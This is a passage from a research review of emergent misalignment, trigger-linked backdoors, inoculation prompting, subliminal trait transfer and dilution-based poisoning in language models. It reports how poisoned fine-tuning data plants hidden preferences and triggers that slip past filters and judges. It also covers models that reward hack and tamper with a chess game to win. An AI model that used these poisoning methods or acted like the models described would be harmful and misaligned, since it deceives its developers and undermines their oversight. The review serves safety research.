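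Training on good examples afterwards nearly removed the effect, leaving 0.41 percent of answers misaligned. That is about ten of the 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and they came from two of the eight questions. A trace of the effect remained, but this does not show that later training is futile.

The educational control dataset seemed harmless in the original study, but it also produced misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the prompt resembled the training data. Models trained on secure code had misalignment rates near zero with the same cue. In GPT-4o, the educational data led to only 0.3 percent misaligned answers with that cue.

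### Why a cue can bring the misalignment back

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on the bad examples changes the model in two ways. It shifts the model's general tendencies, and it also teaches tendencies tied to features of the training context, such as code templates. A simple way to write this is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = u + c · t(x)

where p is the probability of a misaligned answer, u is the general tendency, c is the part tied to the context, and t(x) is 1 if prompt x contains the cue and 0 otherwise. As with the sleeper agents' tag, training without the cue gives the model little reason to change c, though it lowers u.

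The published rates allow a rough estimate of c. For GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone, the cue raised the rate from 20 to 65 percent, multiplying the odds p/(1 − p) by about 7. When 80 percent of the training data was ordinary conversations, the cue raised the rate from below 0.4 to 22.3 percent, multiplying the odds by at least 70. The two experiments used somewhat different coding cues, so the comparison is approximate. The larger increase in odds with ordinary conversations fits the finding, discussed later with the dilution experiments, that clean data can strengthen the link between a trait and its trigger.

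Mai and Kaczér describe the same problem as a spurious correlation. If a training set contains bad medical advice and unrelated good conversations, medical contexts always come with bad answers. The model can then learn to misbehave whenever the user mentions health, even if the request is about something else. With 20 percent good conversations added, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to 5.6 percent of ordinary questions, but to 58.2 percent when the question followed a sentence about the user's health. The figures were 18.9 percent for security cues and 41.9 percent for legal ones. Sentences about unrelated everyday matters had much less effect.

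To break the correlation, Mai and Kaczér copied sentences describing the user's situation from the training requests and added them to the start of half of the good conversations, leaving the answers unchanged. With a cue present, this cut broad misalignment to between 2.6 and 12.8 percent, but the model still gave bad advice more than 92 percent of the time when users asked for advice in the trained field.

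They also read every misaligned answer that remained with a cue after this treatment. In 74 to 90 percent of them, depending on the field, the model had ignored the question and given bad advice about the cue. For example, a user who mentioned stomach pain and then said they were bored might get bad medical advice. This is the trained behavior with a loose trigger, although a judge scores it as broad misalignment. Most of the misalignment before the treatment was not of this kind, since it was nearly as common on prompts that could not be read as requests for advice in the field. Still, a high rate of misalignment with a cue does not by itself show that a model has learned anything more general than the examples taught.

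The same caution applies to the models that received no good examples. About 40 percent of their answers to cued questions were incoherent, mostly because the model responded to the cue. The measure leaves out incoherent answers, so the reported rate of 63.4 percent for security cues could mean that only about 38 percent of all answers were misaligned.

A cue may confine misbehavior to requests that contain it even when the training data includes no good examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters entirely on harmful medical advice, always with the same formatting instruction in the request. The models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 12 to 23 percent of the time with the instruction and at most 1 percent of the time without it. The separation was weaker in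 models trained on harmful financial advice, which gave misaligned answers up to 16 percent of the time without the instruction.

Rewording the instruction halved the rate in one model, from 21.8 percent to 10 or 11 percent, but did not remove the effect. Saxena concludes that the models respond to the meaning of the instruction and so differ from ordinary backdoors, which break when the trigger changes. But Lelle's adapters had a fixed payload and still tolerated some variation in the trigger. The reworded instructions also still told the model how to format its answer, so it might have reacted to any formatting instruction. A matched control with an unrelated format, such as a numbered list, would help distinguish these explanations.

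### Inoculation prompts

A third remedy changes the instructions that accompany the bad examples. An inoculation prompt asks for the unwanted behavior during training, to keep the model from showing it elsewhere. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a small experiment that trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model still wrote in capitals once the instruction was removed, but it reliably used English.

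The explanation they favor is that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training has less to change. This follows from the way training adjusts a model. If p is the probability that the model gives the example answer, the training error is L = −log p, and its gradient with respect to the answer's score s is

∂L/∂s = p − 1

Suppose the model would write an insecure answer with probability 0.01 without an instruction and 0.6 when told to be malicious (invented numbers). Adding the instruction during training shrinks the gradient from −0.99 to −0.4, and whatever the model learns may depend on the instruction. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, only prompts that described the unwanted behavior worked, while a similar prompt that only mentioned writing code for users did not.

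A single instruction telling the model that it was malicious and evil nearly eliminated emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, reward hacking (explained below) and odd aesthetic preferences. The models still learned the narrow behavior. Without the instruction, even training on the aesthetic preferences made the model broadly misaligned, although a preference such as liking an out-of-tune recorder is harmless.

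Tan and colleagues also built a version of the insecure-code data with a trigger, adding a rare string to the requests in 6,000 insecure examples but not in 6,000 secure ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the general questions when the string was present and aligned answers otherwise, so an attacker could use a conventional trigger to control emergent misalignment. An inoculation prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" stopped the trigger from working, even though it did not identify the string or the poisoned examples.

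But inoculation can also create triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the malicious instruction, then found that telling them to be truthful, or to seek the truth, brought misalignment back. Rates varied by instruction, reaching 31 percent, and were especially high when the instruction told the model not to fear giving offense. The harmless instructions did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code. The inoculated models may have learned to misbehave after any short description of what kind of assistant they are, though nobody has tested that directly.

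Two changes to the training reduced conditional misalignment in some models. In one experiment, models learned to answer trivia questions wrongly under an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written itself, repeating the prompt at test time produced misaligned answers to the general questions 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the training answers. Harmless variants of the prompt no longer triggered misaligned answers. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In a second experiment, including the reasoning that preceded each wrong answer cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. The reasoning usually explains that the user wants a wrong answer, which may make the behavior seem innocent, as an educational request does.

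### A persona behind a formatting instruction

Betley and colleagues created a more elaborate payload in another 2025 study, which Dubiński and colleagues re-examined. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with individually harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for the favorite composer. All 90 requests contained the same unusual formatting instruction, while the 3,000 ordinary examples in the training data did not. The model normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When the instruction appeared, it took on the persona of Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

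The trigger is as narrow as any in the backdoor experiments, but no training example contained a misaligned answer. The model must have linked the answers to Hitler and filled in the rest of the character from its pretraining. This supports the LessWrong commenter's argument that poison may only need to link a familiar pattern of behavior to a cue. The Hitler persona took far fewer examples to instill than Lamerton and Roger's loyalty, although Hitler is a far more familiar character than a covert supporter of one particular politician.

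Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with an inoculation prompt that invited the model to role-play an unexpected character, and excluded one in which the inoculation did not work. When the formatting instruction was present, uninoculated models gave Hitler's name 31 percent of the time, while most of the inoculated models almost never did. But when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back in, the name appeared nearly every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back. An instruction to be funny when role-playing produced the name in 0 to 90 percent of answers, depending on the training run. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, left far fewer prompts that could trigger the persona.

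The models gave misaligned answers less often than they called themselves Hitler. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 6 percent of the time, or 13 percent with the inoculation prompt restored. A model could use the name in nearly every conversation and still give acceptable answers to most general questions, so adopting a persona's name does not guarantee that the model will act as that persona in other respects.

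### Context-dependent misalignment after reward hacking

The models described so far learned from fixed examples. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar effect after reinforcement learning in realistic conditions at Anthropic. Their models had learned reward hacking, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to Dubiński and colleagues, these models also became misaligned in other ways. Safety training on conversations then removed the misalignment from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some evaluations where the model acted as an agent, using tools over several steps. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment.

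Inoculation worked better in the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues than in most of those by Dubiński and colleagues. A prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun to use the method when training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Models in reinforcement learning learn from their own outputs, these models also reasoned before answering, and reward hacking may be less strongly associated with malice than insecure code is. MacDiarmid and colleagues also did not repeat the training prompt during evaluation. When they rewrote finished episodes to include the permission and trained on them as fixed examples, misalignment returned, especially on agent tasks.

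This set-up is closer to the rat experiments than training on any fixed dataset, because a model that exploits a scoring flaw is rewarded for an outcome it produces. If training can turn a response into a goal, reinforcement learning seems more likely to do so than imitation of a few thousand texts. An attacker might exploit this by supplying a training task with a flawed grader, without writing any misaligned examples. However, the reported results are rates of misbehavior, which can't be used to determine whether the models would have stopped if the scores had lost their value.

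### Reducing the triggers that inoculation leaves

Researchers proposed two ways in 2026 to keep the benefits of inoculation without the unwanted triggers. In one of them, *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used the inoculation prompt only for examples that contained the unwanted behavior. They also set aside a clean subset of 5 percent of the data, repeated it until it filled a quarter of the training run, and paired it with many different ordinary instructions, including some that forbade the behavior. This showed the model that most instructions call for normal answers.

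Across six pairs of models and behaviors, this method led to less unwanted behavior than ordinary inoculation when the instructions did not ask for it. It also reduced emergent misalignment in all three set-ups that used harmful advice. The method depends on keeping bad examples out of the clean subset, where they substantially increased the unwanted behavior. Clean examples left under the inoculation prompt did little damage.

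The inoculation prompt remained a trigger. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened it by replacing some of the bad answers under the prompt with good ones. The behavior declined roughly in proportion, with about half remaining when half of the bad answers were replaced. They also trained models to show the behavior mainly when a password accompanied the prompt. A provider could strip the password from users' messages to limit who can set off the behavior, but the password is also a deliberate backdoor.

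In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with an adapter. They trained this adapter to show the unwanted behavior, froze it, and kept it active while they trained a second adapter on the actual task. They then deleted the first adapter. Because the first adapter already supplied the unwanted behavior, training put less pressure on the second to learn it.

The basic version of this method produced fewer and weaker surprise triggers than inoculation prompts did. It also worked for behaviors a prompt could not bring out, such as writing in a new cipher. But models trained this way retained less of the behavior the researchers wanted, and variants that retained more also had more triggers. The intervals around the averages were too wide to determine how much better the method is.

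### An adopted character or a pursued outcome

Emergent misalignment is hard to reconcile with a simple triggered response. The insecure-code examples contain no answers about gender roles, dinner guests or ruling the world, yet the model answers such questions in a broadly similar spirit. Even when this behavior requires a trigger, the trigger activates a way of answering that no fixed list of outputs would capture. On the two dimensions from the start of this report, conditional misalignment occurs in a limited range of situations but involves a wide range of actions, like the hypothetical office assistant that behaves perfectly until it receives a password.

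A broad disposition explains these results without a goal. Pretraining text contains many villains, careless advisers and internet trolls, and fine-tuning on a few thousand insecure programs may make the model more likely to write as one of them. Studies of internal representations support this explanation, since they have found features associated with a misaligned persona that fine-tuning strengthens. A persona also explains why the answers are so varied. Praising Nazis, recommending fraud and claiming that AI should rule humans do not serve any single outcome, but a villain in a story might do all three.

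The standard questions cannot distinguish this explanation from a goal, because the answers have no consequences. A model that says it would seize power as ruler of the world has expressed an attitude but has not tried to seize power. The broader benchmark by Domingues and colleagues has the same limit, since it also scores answers to prompts. A high rate of misaligned answers on any of these tests could come from a model that would take harmful steps to reach a goal, or from one that only writes in an unpleasant voice.

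Changing which advice causes harm would help to distinguish a model that has the goal of harming the user from one that has a reckless character. Suppose a model trained on bad medical advice usually tells patients to skip their appointments. An experimenter could tell it that the clinic is a fraud whose treatments injure people. A model with the goal of harming the user would then have a reason to recommend the appointment, while a reckless one would probably still tell people to skip it. The experimenter would need to compare the trained model with the original, which should also advise against the clinic, and check that the trained model understood that the clinic was dangerous.

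A persona can have goals, however. A model that plays a schemer while acting as an agent with tools might choose actions that serve the schemer's goals for as long as it plays the part. Narrow data could then produce goal-directed behavior by instilling a disposition, and the attacker would only have to select the persona. This possibility is worth testing because misalignment persisted in MacDiarmid and colleagues' agent tasks.

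Emergent misalignment would still be a poor way for an attacker to make a model favor company X. The insecure-code data made models generally hostile or reckless but not loyal to anyone, and the results varied with the model, random seed and length of training. An attacker would need the model to act for one beneficiary and behave normally toward everyone else. The persona backdoor shows that a small dataset can specify a particular character, but neither the attacker nor the developer could easily predict which other prompts would bring that character out.

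## Traits passed on through data that does not show them

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through training data that shows no sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They had one model, the teacher, write text unrelated to one of its traits, then trained a second model, the student, on that text. The student acquired the trait. In their best-known example, a teacher that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and the student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. A careful reader could have noticed the insecure code in the insecure-code dataset, but would have found nothing in this data. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

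Passing on a trait through data that does not show it would appeal to an attacker who wanted to plant a loyalty, because searching the data for the principal's name would find nothing to remove. But most of the experiments only ask the student model to name a favorite, and a model can name a country as its favorite without acting to benefit it.

### How a preference travels through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure.

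1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (an instruction that precedes every conversation) saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining answers. The student starts as a copy of the same model and never sees the prompt about cats.
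5. They ask the student for its favorite animal, in 50 wordings with 100 answers each, and count the answers that contain "cat".

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues ran this procedure on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles both images and text, with 100,000 number sequences per teacher. The original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8 percent of its answers, compared with 42 percent for the students of a cat-loving teacher. A preference does not always transfer, however. In Qwen2.5-7B, Nief and colleagues transferred a preference for wolves, eagles and owls but not for dolphins.

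The teacher and student also need to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same for a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer everyday instructions unrelated to counting, and trained students on the answers. A student with the same base model improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent accuracy at counting letters. A student based on Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, scored 9.5 percent, no better than its control, although it reached 80.9 percent when they trained it on counting directly.

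A short calculation suggests why the common starting point matters. Let θ be the weights that the two models share at the start, and θ + δ the teacher's weights after a small change that gave it the trait. On prompt x, the outputs of the two models then differ by about J(x)δ, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

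Δθ = η Σ J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δθ = η Σ ‖J(x)δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the prompts are about, so imitating the teacher on numbers moves the student slightly toward the teacher in general. A student with different starting weights differs from the teacher in many ways besides δ, and its training step has no particular relation to δ. The calculation covers a single small step and does not show how strongly the student acquires the trait. It also assumes that training changed the teacher, whereas the cat-loving teacher differs from the student only in its prompt.

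### From favorite animals to cheating at chess

According to *Beyond Owls*, earlier studies had passed on favorite animals, a preferred language, flattery of the user, and malicious personas like those in emergent misalignment. Researchers can also produce all of these traits by prompting a model or adjusting its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. Dubiński and colleagues tried traits that are harder to produce, including a backdoor.

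Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers then wrote number sequences, and the researchers kept the half that were most characteristic of the teacher. Three students trained on these numbers answered in French on an average of 23.5 percent of prompts with a female name from the teachers' training, with individual students ranging from 15.0 to 38.8 percent. They never did so on prompts with a male name or no name. With new female names the rate was 20.2 percent. The students therefore learned both the response and the condition that triggers it. The dilution experiments in the next section address whether clean data can strengthen such a link.

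The chess experiment comes closer to measuring action. Its teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a fixed vector added to its activations. The researchers had optimized this vector to make the model cheat in a game it could win only by tampering, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The teacher won 90.6 percent of its games this way. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games and won 43.2 percent, while the original model tried to cheat in 10.9 percent. Students of unaltered teachers, or of teachers with random vectors added, tried in at most 7.3 percent. With 64 games per student, chance can move each student's rate by about 12 points either way, far too little to explain the gap.

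These students chose their actions over many steps and found ways to tamper with the game that did not appear in any number sequence. But the aim of winning came from the task, and the numbers changed the student's readiness to cheat for it. A matched control would use an opponent weak enough to beat fairly. A student that still cheated would have a disposition to cheat, while one that cheated only when it could not win otherwise would be using cheating as a means.

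Both experiments also gave the students more information than an attacker usually could. At each position, the students learned the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens instead of only the token it wrote. Developers who distill one model into another may well train this way, but an outsider who slips text into a dataset cannot supply probabilities. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the written numbers for the backdoor, they needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. The student's rate of French answers reached 17.0 percent, then fell to 8.5 percent by the end of training.

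### Phantom Transfer

Few developers train on random numbers, and the need for a shared base model also limits an attacker. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) got around both problems by having teacher models answer Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions. The teachers were Google's open model Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A system prompt told the teacher to write with positive sentiment toward a target, and the user message asked for short answers, so the dataset looked like an attempt to make a model concise. The main targets were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom.

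Two filters then removed visible traces of the target. The first discarded any example that matched one of about 100 patterns, including indirect ones such as "Parliament" for the United Kingdom. The second was another language model, GPT-5.1-mini, which read an explanation of the attack and rated each example three times for positive sentiment toward the target. Any rating above zero led to removal.

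Draganov and colleagues asked the students to name a favorite, using 50 different wordings of the question, and counted how often they named the target. The preference transferred for nearly every combination of teacher, student and target, though GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective dataset in favor of Stalin. Data written by Gemma-3 also changed models from other families. Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan in 74 percent of cases and Catholicism in 40 percent, and Qwen3-14B named them in 96 and 12 percent. Models trained on clean data never named either.

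They then applied defenses to the data before training. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on Gemma-3's data.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Informed judge removes suspicious examples | Another model rewrites every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

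The judge in the third column was given the target and the method, yet it flagged at most 5.8 percent of the poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues conclude that the attack survives all 11 data-level defenses they tested, including random removal. The evidence supports this conclusion for filtering. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets. They call the reductions from rewriting marginal, which understates them, since rewriting also cut the rate for Reagan in GPT-4.1 mini from 78 to 24 percent. The individual figures are noisy because 50 answers leave an interval of about 13 points either way and the questions were rewordings of one another.

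The attack works only when poisoned examples make up a large share of the data. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack therefore suits a supplier who delivers a whole fine-tuning dataset better than an outsider who can add a few documents to a large one.

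The transfer between model families also suggests that the data contained more than meaningless traces. Draganov and colleagues think different models learn the same associations between subtle wording and particular subjects. Answers to open-ended requests, which leave room for tone, transferred the sentiment far better than answers to narrow ones. One example the judge removed from the United Kingdom data contained only a list of things people forget to buy for a party, with a British term for trash bags. However, when the researchers generated unfiltered data by adding a sentiment vector to the teacher's activations, the text openly praised the target but transferred the sentiment less well. They find this result confusing.

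Reasoning and code can carry a preference too. Cloud and colleagues transferred traits through both, and Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, passed on animal preferences through worked solutions to school math problems and color preferences through Python code. But Zhao and Zhong too scored stated favorites, measuring how much more probable each animal or color became as an answer. An attacker could therefore hide a preference in reasoning traces or ordinary answers, but these experiments do not show that a student would act on it. Draganov and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or effects on coding quality.

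### Competing explanations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that most of the effect comes from a single direction in the model's activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push behavior in a certain direction. To compute the teacher's vector, they averaged the difference that the trait prompt makes:

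v_teacher = average over prompts x of [ h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

where h is the activation. They measured the change that fine-tuning makes in the student in the same way, as v_student, and found that it came to align closely with v_teacher during training. Adding v_student to the original model raised its liking for the animal, and undoing the change along v_student in the trained student removed more than half of the trait. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost nothing transferred.

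This account explains why some preferences fail to transfer. Of 16 animals, students mostly picked up preferences for those whose vector shifted the original model's answers, and the four whose vector had no effect did not transfer. Students also learned random vectors, which had no recognizable effect on behavior. A vector extracted from one model did little to predict the numbers that another model wrote, which fits the need for a shared base model. The account fits Phantom Transfer less well, because there the sentiment transferred between model families.

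The chess teacher worked out how to tamper with the game even though its only modification was one added vector. A vector can therefore bring out elaborate behavior that the model is already capable of, although a constant push in one direction may seem more like a broad disposition than a goal. The chess result gives no reason to think that a vector could make a model work out new interests to serve.

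Nief and colleagues regard the effect as an artifact of low-rank adaptation. As they increased the adapter's rank, the transfer grew and then shrank, peaking at different ranks for different animals. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt. When they trained a student under Qwen's default system prompt, "wolf" was the favorite animal in 50.4 percent of its answers under that prompt, 12.9 percent without a system prompt, and 19.9 percent under one that named ChatGPT. Most of the effect remained when they switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and little remained when they switched it off there. The system prompt therefore worked much like an unintended trigger.

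Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and with adapters they found it only when they used Adam or a similar optimizer. Amjith and colleagues found more persistence when they looked beyond the sampled answers. The probability that their students gave the trait as an answer rose by an average factor of about 48 at rank 8 and about 31 at rank 256. In the cat experiment, students with fully trained weights also led an image generator to draw cats more often. The strongest effects in the original study came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, which Nief and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

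A single steering vector does not explain all of this transfer either. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a function no model could have met in pretraining. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, and the best steering vector explained 39 percent. On inputs halfway between those in the teacher's training, the student still explained 29 percent, but the vector explained only 11 percent. This skill transferred only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities.

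Much of the signal that carries a trait through number data may be simple. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a test on small Pythia models that replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws, preserving only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. The altered data still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer. A defender who checks only the content of each example would miss such a signal because it lies in frequencies across the whole dataset.

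The student can also end up with a trait that resembles the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong measured how data from a teacher with trait z change the student's probability of answering with trait z′:

SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log [ p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q) ]

When a teacher model's favorite color was emerald, a student trained on its data could shift more toward "green" than toward "emerald". In 75.3 percent of 900 combinations of teacher and setting, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56.4 percent, a trait from the same group did, such as another shade of green. These gains were measured on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates gains for rare answers because a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as one from 10 to 100 percent, but the pattern also held for final probabilities. An attacker who hid a liking for one printer company in number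 data might therefore get a model that likes a rival of similar size.

### A preference or only a concept

Before Amjith and colleagues, the preference experiments all used teachers that liked the target, such as cats. Such experiments cannot show whether the student learned to like cats or only became more likely to think of them, because either would lead it to name the cat as its favorite animal. Amjith and colleagues therefore added teachers that hated the target, and asked three students of each kind of teacher which animal they loved and which they hated.

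| Model | Names a cat as an animal it loves | Names a cat as an animal it hates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 0% |
| Students of a teacher that loves cats | 42% | 0% |
| Students of a teacher that hates cats | 39% | 20% |

The 20 percent average comes almost entirely from one of the three students, which named a cat in 60 percent of its answers, while the other two did so in less than 1 percent. Students of cat-hating teachers answer the usual question just like students of cat-loving ones. They seem to have acquired the concept of a cat, which then appears in their answers when someone asks for an animal they love.

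Images gave a similar result. Amjith and colleagues used the students to encode the text prompts for an image generator. On prompts about a loved animal, students of cat-loving teachers raised the share of cat pictures by 16.5 percentage points and students of cat-hating teachers raised it by 7.8. On prompts about a hated animal, the increases were 25.2 and 15.1 points. Cat-hating teachers had the same effect more weakly. The increase was larger on negative prompts for both groups of students, so there was no sign that cat-hating teachers had specifically taught their students to associate cats with hatred.

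Sentiment did carry over for other traits. Students of teachers that loved the color crimson named it as their favorite in 65 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for students of teachers that hated it. For owls, the figures were 9 and 0 percent. Even so, students of teachers that hated crimson or owls gave a higher probability to naming them as favorites than the original model did.

Amjith and colleagues also found the sentiment in the students' weights. Their method, the weight lens, ranks words by how strongly the adapter's changes point along each word's internal representation. For students of teachers that loved an animal or color, it usually ranked the trait first among 12,688 English words. For students of teachers that hated one, a version covering all layers ranked "disgusting" first in all 19 cases. When the candidates included phrases such as "hate owl", the phrase matching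 the teacher's attitude and subject ranked first for 11 of the 19. So the student's weights reflect the teacher's attitude, even though its answers to a question about favorites may not.

Draganov and colleagues also asked for the student's least favorite thing, which would expose a model that merely repeats the target's name. The cat experiment shows that this precaution is only partial, because two of the three students with a cat-hating teacher almost never named a cat as hated. A student can therefore often name the target as its favorite and rarely as its least favorite, even when its teacher does not like the target. Such a student might still behave as if it likes cats, which is enough for some purposes, but an attacker who wants it to inherit the teacher's attitude cannot tell from its favorites whether it has. Amjith and colleagues used only prompted teachers and trained their main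 students on written numbers, and they note that training on probabilities might transfer sentiment more reliably.

The problem is greater for loyalty, since a model can think of its principal often, or even like it, without acting in its interests. The teacher models in Phantom Transfer were told to write warmly about the United Kingdom, not to advance its interests, and nobody checked whether they would. The students' answers are good evidence that hidden data can plant a broad disposition, or at least a concept, in models from several families, but they are not evidence of a secret loyalty in the stronger sense that Draganov and colleagues give as the motive for their study.

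### From liking a country to acting for it

An experiment could test for loyalty by filtering data as in Phantom Transfer but using different teachers and tasks. Four teachers would answer the same everyday instructions: one prompted to love the United Kingdom, one to think about it without any preference, one to hate it, and one to covertly advance its interests. The researchers would first confirm that the last teacher steers decisions in Britain's favor, because a student is unlikely to inherit a habit its teacher lacks. They would then filter the data, train a student on each dataset, and train another on clean data.

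The test tasks would ask the student to decide or draft something that affects Britain, without inviting praise. For instance, the student might advise a shipping company on whether to build a depot at a Dutch site or a slightly worse British one. In a second version, a document in the file would explain that the company expects to lose money and that the British government has guaranteed the depot's losses, so choosing the British site would hurt Britain.

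| What the student acquired | Favorite country | British site slightly worse | British site would now hurt Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept of Britain | Names Britain more often | Mentions Britain more; may pick the site because it comes to mind | About the same as before |
| A liking for Britain | Names Britain more often | Favors the British site | Probably still favors it |
| The goal of benefiting Britain | Names Britain more often, unless it hides the goal | Favors the British site | Recommends the Dutch site |

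The student trained on clean data would provide the baseline for both versions, and the researchers would repeat the tasks with the two countries' names swapped. To detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in choices of the British site, with the usual 80 percent chance of finding it, they would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

separate tasks for each student, many more than the 50 rewordings of one question in Phantom Transfer.

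The student of the teacher that hates Britain would be the most informative control. If it also favored the British site, the concept of Britain alone would be enough to bias decisions, and similar results from the student of the teacher that loves Britain could not count as loyalty. If only the student of the covertly loyal teacher chose the British site when that choice helped Britain and the Dutch site when it didn't, the filtered data would have carried something very close to a goal.

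## When a trait attaches to a trigger: dilution experiments and a statistical account

Phantom Transfer worked only when poisoned examples made up a large share of the data. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poison that had little or no effect alone produced a backdoor once they mixed it with clean examples of the same kind. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

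### Number lists that taught a model to answer in German

The main experiment adds a trigger to subliminal learning. The teacher, Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German, continued number lists for users with one particular first name. The same model without the instruction wrote clean lists for users with other names or none. The researchers kept only plain lists of five to ten whole numbers, so no training example contained a German word. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists and asked it ten everyday questions, such as a request for a short story, with and without the trigger name.

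A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the student answered in German in 72 percent of its replies to users with the trigger name and in none of its replies to anyone else. Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model from Google, went from 0 to 98.7 percent in a similar experiment.

Adding clean data also lengthens training, but Qwen3-8B gave no German answers when trained for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones led to German answers at most 4 percent of the time, about as often for unfamiliar names as for the trigger name, so the problem was not too little poison. The trigger was essential, since removing the names from every example brought the rate of German answers to zero in all nine settings tested, including some where it had exceeded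 90 percent. Replacing all the clean lists with everyday instructions also brought it to zero.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when all of them were clean or all were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent were poisoned. A second, independent set of runs reached only 36.7 percent with that mixture, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

### Bird names, reward hacking and handwritten digits

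Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three settings where no teacher model passes on a hidden trait. The table shows how often the trait appeared. Its first three rows are for Qwen3-8B.

| Poison and trait | Trigger present, poison alone | Trigger present, clean data added | Trigger absent, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists; answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Archaic bird names; 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
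| Reward hacking; misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Mislabeled digits; other digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The bird names come from the study that produced the Hitler persona. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used, and the model began to answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Open models hardly showed the effect. Clarke and colleagues put the trigger name before 600 requests answered with archaic bird names, and other names before 20,000 requests answered with bird names from the same book that are still in use.

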